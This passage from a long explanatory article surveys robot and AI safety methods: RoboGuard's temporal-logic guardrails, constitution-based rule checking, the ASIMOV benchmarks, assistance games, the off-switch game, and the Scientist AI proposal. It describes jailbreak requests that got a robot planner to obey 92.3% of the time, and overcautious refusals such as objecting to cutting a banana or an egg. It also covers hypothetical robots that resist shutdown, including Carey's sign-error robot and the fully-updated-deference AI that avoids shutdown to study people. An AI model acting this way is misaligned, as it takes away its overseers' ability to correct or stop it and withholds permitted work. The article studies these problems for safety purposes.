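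Even the corrected formula has no deadline, so a robot that stays in the doorway for twenty minutes and then returns to the hall satisfies it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of logic may not suit cases where the robot's physical motion is critical to safety, and say that designers could use another notation instead.

### How well RoboGuard worked

The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a dangerous area and driving into someone. Each was tested in ten wordings and three simulated environments, giving 210 trials for each way of asking. Without RoboGuard, the planner complied in 1.3% of trials when the testers asked directly for the harmful behaviour, and in 92.3% when they used requests designed to get past its own safeguards. RoboGuard cut the latter rate to 2.3%. The highest rate with RoboGuard was 5.2%, when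 the testers could also see RoboGuard's internal workings.

In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful plans. The robot completed every safe task in both the simulated and real tests.

The result on harmful plans is strong, but the result on safe plans is weaker than it looks. The real robot was given only ten safe tasks, so a guardrail that wrongly refused one safe task in ten, on average, would still have about a 35% chance of allowing all ten. Most of the listed tasks, such as counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, also carried little risk of breaking a rule. Tasks that look dangerous but aren't, such as fetching a hammer for a carpenter, would better test whether the guardrail is too cautious.

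Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking program always enforces the constraints it receives, so any harmful plan that gets through must have satisfied constraints that were wrong or incomplete. In their tests, most of the constraints the language model missed involved timing or subtle meanings. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the share of harmful plans that got through in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The language model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

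Designers can also change the rules without retraining anything. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, because the robot's job is to find people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. In this setting, 2.5% of harmful plans got through with RoboGuard, compared with 97.5% without it.

### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has tried leaving the rules in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt and ask the model whether a proposed instruction breaks any of them. No one has to translate the rules into logic, but the model has to interpret them again for each instruction.

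The researchers generated most of their constitutions from data. They began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. A model suggested a way to make each scene dangerous, such as putting a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator made the change. The model then made up a situation, wrote good and bad instructions for it, and proposed rules that would forbid the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

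Whether an action is acceptable depends as much on the situation as on what the image shows. Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

Another program combined the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. In a step called auto-amending, a model generated a case in which following a rule would be wrong, then rewrote the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law seems to forbid a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

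Sermanet and colleagues had volunteers or raters vote on whether instructions were undesirable, then counted how often the model gave the same answer. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, includes scenes like those above, situations based on hospital injury reports, and dilemmas from science fiction. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the same model without one.

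Most of that gap comes from an unusual test condition. Both figures average a normal mode with an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution, if it has one:

| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
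| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. Even that gain may be overstated, because Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, and the highest score among so many is likely to be partly luck. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%. Three words give little guidance, so most of the judgement evidently came from the model.

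Detailed rules helped far more when the model's own judgement was unreliable. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whether the model's values are good or bad, whereas "do no harm" does not. But the best constitution had 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, the length of a short book, and few people would check it carefully. One with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a much better tradeoff. Amending also made some constitutions worse, including Asimov's.

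Sermanet and colleagues also had the model watch live video and judge spoken instructions. It refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. The researchers count the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some hospitals but would make most robots useless.

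### Later ASIMOV tests

The first ASIMOV tests mainly measured whether a model could recognise a bad instruction. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues made the questions harder and added video in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Five people labelled each written scenario and each video, and the researchers removed those on which the labellers disagreed too much.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could still prevent the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a robot moving at one metre a second to travel 75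 centimetres.

The test most relevant to guardrails gave models an exact rule about the robot's body. For example, a robot might be able to lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and had particular trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. After further training on just 200 examples, a Google robotics model broke the rule less often than any of the leading models, so at least part of the problem seems fixable.

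Google released a new generation of robot models in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model follows safety instructions significantly better than its predecessor. It can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), nevertheless forbids users from relying on the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport.

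### Hazards that appear during a task

RoboGuard and the first ASIMOV tests mostly concern obviously unsafe instructions, but many household accidents begin with a reasonable one. If a robot is asked to heat soup, for example, the danger arises only afterward, when it leaves the stove on.

IS-Bench, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether robots deal with household risks at the right point in a task. For example, a robot should move a cloth away from the burner before cooking and turn off the stove afterwards. The benchmark has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The planners Lu and colleagues tested generally failed to notice such hazards. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

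A guardrail that can only reject plans or halt the robot is poorly suited to these hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises temporal-logic monitors for aborting the task when the robot should remove the danger and continue. Temporal logic can express the duty to turn off the stove exactly, as G(turn_on(stove) -> F(turn_off(stove))), and a checker could use this formula to reject any plan that leaves the stove on. But rejecting the plan doesn't add the missing step, and halting a robot that has already lit the stove increases the danger because the stove stays on.

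Temporal logic can also show what a robot did wrong while completing a task successfully. SafeVLA-Bench applies safety formulas to recordings of simulated robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports the benchmark's finding that 38% to 56% of successful runs in one set of household tasks broke at least one safety rule. A robot can put a coffee pot on the burner as instructed but knock into something else on the way, and a test that checks only the pot will count the run as a success.

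### Can people check the formulas?

Formal rules are attractive partly because people can inspect them before the robot moves. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. STL stands for *signal temporal logic*, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the kind of logic RoboGuard uses. It could add the deadline missing from the exit rule, for example by requiring the robot to be out of the doorway within ten seconds.

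In one experiment, 62 people judged whether sets of constraints written in signal temporal logic would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. Some participants saw the constraints as formulas, and others saw them in words or as decision trees. On average, their judgements were correct only 45% of the time. People who already knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

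The participants were also biased towards approval, so they judged working specifications more accurately than faulty ones. This is a weakness in a safety check, which is meant to catch the faulty ones.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to have a person sign off a page of formulas, but it matters less for a single short constraint. Most people could learn to read G(!goto(region_1)) in a minute, and RoboGuard's language model gives a reason in English for each constraint. Noticing what a set of constraints still allows is harder. The table of plans for the exit rule suggests a better method, in which a computer finds plans that satisfy the formulas and people look for any they would object to. People can see that a robot is standing in a doorway much more easily than they can see that a formula permits it.

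### Rule, translation or perception

Engineers can trace a failure by replacing one part of the system at a time. Suppose a robot whose safety rules have been turned into formulas blocks an exit. The engineers first correct its map by hand. If the robot then stays clear of the exit, its perception was at fault. If it still blocks the exit, they have an expert rewrite the formula. If the robot obeys a correct formula on a correct map and people still object to what it does, the rule itself needs changing.

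RoboGuard's simulated tests supplied the map directly, so the harmful plans that got through came mainly from errors in translating the rules, such as overlooking the hammer. The exit formula that omits the inspect command is also a translation error, as is the banana case, where the model misapplied a reasonable rule about protecting fragile items. In the egg case, the owner has to make the rule more specific, because no translator can tell from "avoid harming living things" whether the owner wants an omelette. A rule about door handles that makes a robot useless also needs rewriting, and a robot that leaves the stove on may have no rule about stoves.

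When a rule is already exact, most of the difficulty comes from perception. "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" needs little interpretation, but the model has to judge an object's weight from a picture. The high violation rates in the later ASIMOV tests suggest that perception was a bigger weakness than translation, although those tests differ too much from RoboGuard's for a direct comparison.

Perception errors can also make the other safeguards ineffective. In one demonstration, the testers told a robot to find a person and drive into them. The robot's map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let it explore, then added a constraint as soon as a person appeared on the map. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce, and the robot could have hit them without violating any formula.

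## Planners that are uncertain about their objective

The planners described so far treat their specification as final, so they ignore anything the designers gave no weight. In the 2019 debate, Russell preferred a machine that tries to do what people want without being certain what that is, and that treats whatever they write or do as evidence of it. This uncertainty differs from a world model's uncertainty about what will happen next. For example, a robot may predict perfectly that its route will flatten some flowers but still be uncertain whether anyone minds.

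### Inferring what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a written reward function. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the maps she has in mind, which contain dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't reliably penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive in.

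The remedy is to give the robot a record of the maps Alice was designing for, and to assume that designers usually write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. If w is a candidate for the true reward, w̃ is the reward Alice wrote and M is the setting she wrote it for, then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the reward Alice wrote. V(w̃, w) is how good the behaviour produced by w̃ in M would be if w were the true reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards Alice could have written. β measures how good she is at writing rewards.

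Suppose Alice had only two rewards to choose from, one that sends the robot round a lawn and one that sends it across. If she cares about the grass, going round is worth 3 to her and crossing is worth 1. If she doesn't, going round is still worth 3 but crossing is worth 5. With β = 1, she has an 88% chance of choosing the first reward if she cares about the grass and a 12% chance if she doesn't. A robot that starts out 50% sure that she cares and then sees the first reward should therefore become 88% sure.

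The same calculation doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. Alice's maps had no lava, so her reward produces equally good behaviour on them whether she hates lava or loves it.

The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a direct route takes 5 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour around the lava takes 9 steps. Each step loses the robot 1 point, and the robot considers it equally likely that a square of lava is worth −10 or +10. Lava is then worth 0 on average, so a planner that maximises its average score takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its worst-case score. The direct route could score as low as −25 and the detour always scores −9, so the robot takes the detour.

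In the simulated grid, a robot that planned this way largely avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked much less well when Alice based her reward on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

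A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and think the robot would do better to use its uncertainty as a reason to ask Alice about the lava.

### The off-switch game

When a planner asks a person about its objective, the problem becomes an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design and the off-switch game as examples.

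*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average.

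People make mistakes, however. If the person errs 30% of the time, they allow the good action with probability 0.7 and the bad one with probability 0.3:

0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.4

| Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | Waits |
| 30% | 4 | 4.4 | Waits |
| 40% | 4 | 3.2 | Acts alone |

The robot stops deferring once the error rate passes one in three.

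To the coffee robot, a shutdown only means a lost cup of coffee, but a robot in the off-switch game treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that its action is one of the bad 20%. If the person is a good enough judge, this robot gains nothing by locking the kitchen door, and the designers don't have to think of locks, chairs or showers in advance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always judges correctly. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they use a formula in which errors are rarer when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability

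1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β now means a worse judge. With β = 10, the person wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. This is kinder to deference than a flat error rate, and probably more realistic for an attentive adult.

Deferring isn't always desirable, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. More generally, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences does better than one that always obeys.

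Designers also can't make a robot safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then have trouble telling which actions were worth proposing. In simulations of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Helping to build a house

Planning under uncertainty about someone's goal takes a lot of computing, and for years researchers solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

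Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but they warn that it might then learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the moves so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and to predict the person's next move. A search like the one used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then tries out sequences of moves and scores them by their average reward over the possible houses. Averaging is reasonable here because a wrong block loses only one point and either player can remove it, but it would be a poor way to plan around lava,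 where a mistake can be severe and irreversible.

The assistant practised with a simulated person, which the researchers based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. In tests with this simulated person:

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

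Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest itself.

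This is good evidence that a planner can work with a huge number of possible goals, but those goals are much simpler than human values. Every goal is an arrangement of ten block types in 1,100 positions, so the assistant can represent any house the person might want. The person has a blueprint and doesn't change their mind halfway through, and the house doesn't affect anyone else. The game has no off switch, so the study doesn't test whether the assistant would accept being shut down.

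Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This should encourage the assistant to ask questions and reduce its incentive to deceive the user. However, the judge would score the assistant against the description, so anything missing from the description would again not affect the score.

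*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to cooperate over many rounds. In the long run, the human and the AI assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

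### When the true objective is missing

A robot can't learn an objective that it never considers possible. In the formula for inverse reward design, a candidate with P(w) = 0 keeps zero probability whatever Alice writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Its candidate rewards are weighted sums of those three numbers, and probably none comes close to what Alice wants.

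This can also make a robot disobedient. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and spilled coffee. The owner tells it to take a longer and bumpier route because a baby is asleep in the hall. The order looks bad under any weighting of speed and spills, so the robot treats it as a mistake and goes through the hall. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and that some would have done better to obey every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

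Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often fails to, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they did without a trial, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run.

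Ryan Carey describes a failure that this check may not catch. If a robot's software confuses two actions, the robot may appear to predict its owner's orders perfectly but carry out the wrong action every time. One of the two actions could even be shutting down.

The main example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) is a programming error in an assistance game, which the paper calls by the older name CIRL. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 in either case. It therefore ignores orders to do something else or shut down. The loss of 50 happens 5% of the time, and this average loss of 2.5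 outweighs the possible gains, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders the person gives.

The proofs about deference don't cover this robot, because they assume its beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something like this has gone wrong.

### When the robot misjudges people

The robot's estimate of how often people err also affects whether it defers. In the example with +10 and −20, suppose the person errs 10% of the time but the robot estimates 40%. It acts alone and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have gotten it 6.8. If the person errs 40% of the time but the robot estimates 10%, it waits and gets 3.2 instead of 4. The robot loses 2.8 here by underrating the person and only 0.8 by overrating them, so a designer who is unsure should have the robot trust people more.

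It may matter fairly little if a robot misjudges the overall level of human error. Milli and colleagues prove that one common way of inferring preferences leads to the same actions even if the robot is wrong about how noisy a person's choices are. But this applies only if the noise has the form the robot assumes, and people also make systematic mistakes.

A robot's errors about how much a person values later rewards, or about what the person's actions will lead to, matter more. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide range of models of behaviour, even an arbitrarily small error of either kind can in principle lead to a badly wrong reward. A more familiar version of the problem is a man who always takes the stairs. He may like exercise, or he may believe the lift is broken, and a robot that is wrong about his beliefs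 will be wrong about what he wants.

A robot can also become impossible to correct because it doesn't realise that people are trying to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks they probably want the other possible shape, with one at the side and one on top.

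If the person puts a block at the side, that fits both shapes. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would have put a block at the side half the time. If it started with a 30% belief in the correct shape, its belief rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

The robot's confidence in the right shape is still below half, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top, that would only have strengthened the robot's mistaken belief. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't prevent it from building that shape.

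The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted a block on top would have put one there, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape, and people can correct it whatever it believed at first. The method works in games where people can signal every goal without losing anything, and it depends on people following the convention. Someone who wants one block in each place and happens to start at the side will mislead the robot completely.

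### When the robot is nearly certain

Even a robot with a good model of people has less reason to defer as it learns more. In the same +10 or −20 example, the robot becomes less tolerant of human error as its confidence in the action grows:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
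| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first communicates a preference. If people are fallible, a robot without any uncertainty will disable its off switch.

Asking also takes people's time. At 99%, waiting for a perfect judge is worth only 0.2 more than acting, so the robot won't ask if it counts the interruption as a loss of more than 0.2. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that a robot with many rounds ahead has a reason to ignore a shutdown order. It learns from the order that its first proposal was bad, and if it stays on, it can propose something else. A third reply, "wait", partly fixes this by letting people reject a proposal without shutting the robot down. Many of the robots that disobey in these examples do so fairly harmlessly, by pausing or looking for more information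 instead of carrying out the rejected plan.

A more serious version of the objection is that a robot might resist shutdown now because it expects to learn more later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that avoids shutdown, studies people until it has learned all it can about its objective, and then pursues that objective without them. Suppose the robot in the example could disable its switch, observe its owner for a week and then judge the action with 99% accuracy. That plan is worth about 7.9, compared with 4.4 for deferring to an owner who errs 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that other sources of information could give a robot this incentive to resist shutdown. Researchers are already building robots that seek such information, including one in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026)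 that plans its moves partly to steer people into situations where their next action will show what they want.

Nothing is lost if the robot learns correctly. A robot that is 99% sure and is right 99% of the time needs little supervision, and the owner in the example would be better off after the week of observation. Arbital agrees that if designers could specify a form of uncertainty that reliably led to the right answer, most of the alignment problem would be solved. But if the learning process settles on a wrong answer, the AI will resist correction just as it would have with a fixed objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It would use people's help to identify the colour, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

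Uncertainty is therefore more useful for filling gaps that designers partly anticipated than for handling errors in how the uncertainty was specified. For those errors, Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the robot's software is wrong. In his example, requiring the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the game's value to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and switches the robot off if it does something else. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can switch it off, it does. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes even a correctly programmed robot prefer being switched off to doing its job. The robot must therefore also have no reason to avoid or remove the module, which Carey thinks is feasible but leaves to future work.

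## Separate systems that check a planner's actions

Carey wanted a shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the robot's software was wrong. Two larger proposals extend this idea from shutdown to everything a planner does. Because the planner may be unreliable, both give a separate system the power to stop its actions. One requires a mathematical proof that the planner's behaviour is safe. The other has an AI, trained only to make predictions, estimate how likely an action is to cause harm.

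### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, propose combining a world model and a safety specification, both written in mathematics, with a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may be about a probability, for example that the chance of harm is below one in a million.

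A proof is usually much easier to check than to find, so a powerful but untrusted AI could write both the plan and the proof, and a short, trusted program could check every step of the proof.

But the proof is about the world model, which may be wrong. Suppose a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in the model, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then we can conclude only that the real risk is below about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proven limit. AI systems that are better at mathematics would help find proofs for larger models, but mathematics alone can't show that a model matches the world.

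Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that many of the threats people worry about involve systems, such as human bodies, that nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a strong guarantee. One reply is to use a cautious world model that allows for many ways the world might work. Another is to monitor the system and halt it when events don't fit the model. Both would help, but a more cautious model leaves fewer plans that the verifier can prove safe, and a monitor needs a safe way to halt the system.

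Even with a perfect world model, someone still has to write the specification. A proof rules out every violation of the specification, which is far more than testing can do. But if the coffee robot's specification only forbids disabling a person, the verifier will correctly certify the plan that locks the kitchen door, because that plan doesn't break the rule.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow jobs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme set out to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and to try them in areas such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good models and agreed limits on voltage and frequency. Nobody has a comparable set of limits for a household robot or a general-purpose assistant.

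### How Scientist AI would learn

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, replaces the proof with an estimate. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. Bengio thinks today's AI systems acquire unintended goals, partly by imitating people and partly because their training rewards answers that people like. He wants a predictor that, like a weather model, has no preference about what happens.

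Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe two main differences from ordinary training. The first is that most text enters the training data as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as established facts. The predictor has to explain why people made the statements they did, and one possible explanation is that the statements were true.

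Suppose half of all second-hand ladders are safe. Sellers call a ladder safe 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. A model that imitates sellers will say "it's safe" 75% of the time. Scientist AI should instead conclude that a ladder has a 60% chance of being safe if a seller has called it safe.

The second difference is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If developers kept whichever version of the predictor had been most accurate after release, they might select one that made its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train and select the predictor on a fixed dataset. Developers can add later events to the dataset for a future version, but only as facts for it to explain.

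The predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. A separate program, which people can inspect, uses those forecasts to decide which actions to allow.

### What "harm" has to mean

The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. The guardrail calculates how much higher the *log-odds* of H would be if it released an answer than if it withheld it. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer.

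On this scale, a small increase in the chance of a rare harm can count for more than a much larger increase in the chance of a likely one. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase of about 0.69 on this scale, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 62%, an increase of about 0.49.

Small increases can also accumulate. With α at 0.1, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the log-odds by 0.05. If the increases from a hundred such answers add up, a risk of 0.1% rises to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

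Describing harm in words has an advantage over using a formula. Suppose H is "people have become less able to switch the robot off". A predictor that interprets this sentence correctly should predict that locking the kitchen door makes H more likely, even though the sentence doesn't mention doors. If the predictor is uncertain whether locking the door counts, it can give some weight to the interpretation on which it does, which makes blocking the action more likely.

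H must still be an event that either happens or doesn't. One of the paper's examples is severe mental-health harm to N users of a chatbot. If N is 100, harm to 99 people doesn't count as H, and harm to 1,000 counts the same as harm to 100. Censi and colleagues avoided this problem in their rulebooks by measuring how badly a car broke each rule. Designers could define several events of different severity, but they would have to choose a threshold for each.

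The chosen event, H, could also be the wrong one altogether. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They don't think H has to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to avoid H. This is a good answer to the worry that a badly chosen H would give the predictor bad goals, but it doesn't help when the planner does something harmful that H leaves out.

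The guardrail also works only if withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that designers need a cautious default for actions instead. The same problem arises in Krakovna and colleagues' example of a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing.

### What LawZero has shown

The main result of the July 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much additional risk of H even behind the guardrail:

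P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper groups untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones and defines R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, a dangerous predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is also small, because nothing in the training rewards harm.

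The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number, which is only an illustration, depends almost entirely on it. If a single misconception about vulnerable people caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but not prove it.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimates, not by the actual risk. If the training data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will underestimate it. The argument does not cover mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, or larger systems built around the predictor.

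LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical, and much of the engineering remains to be done. The paper lists what the program that sorts claims from facts must do, but doesn't supply the program. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. LawZero would also retrain existing models in this style, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

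The two proposals could work together. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI could anticipate risks while independent verification and operational controls cover the rest of the system. For example, a predictor might estimate how likely a software patch is to cause problems, and a verifier might then prove that the patch does not change certain files.

### LeCun's answer

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, and should be modelled on an idealised human scientist. LeCun replied, "I completely disagree with the whole premise," in a post that the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces. He doesn't think a system can do anything useful without an objective.

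LeCun agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the opposite of Bengio's approach: AI systems should have goals and be built so that they can do nothing except fulfil them. Such a system "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints" by construction. This is stricter than his 2022 design, which treated guardrails as penalties, but someone would still have to choose the right constraints.

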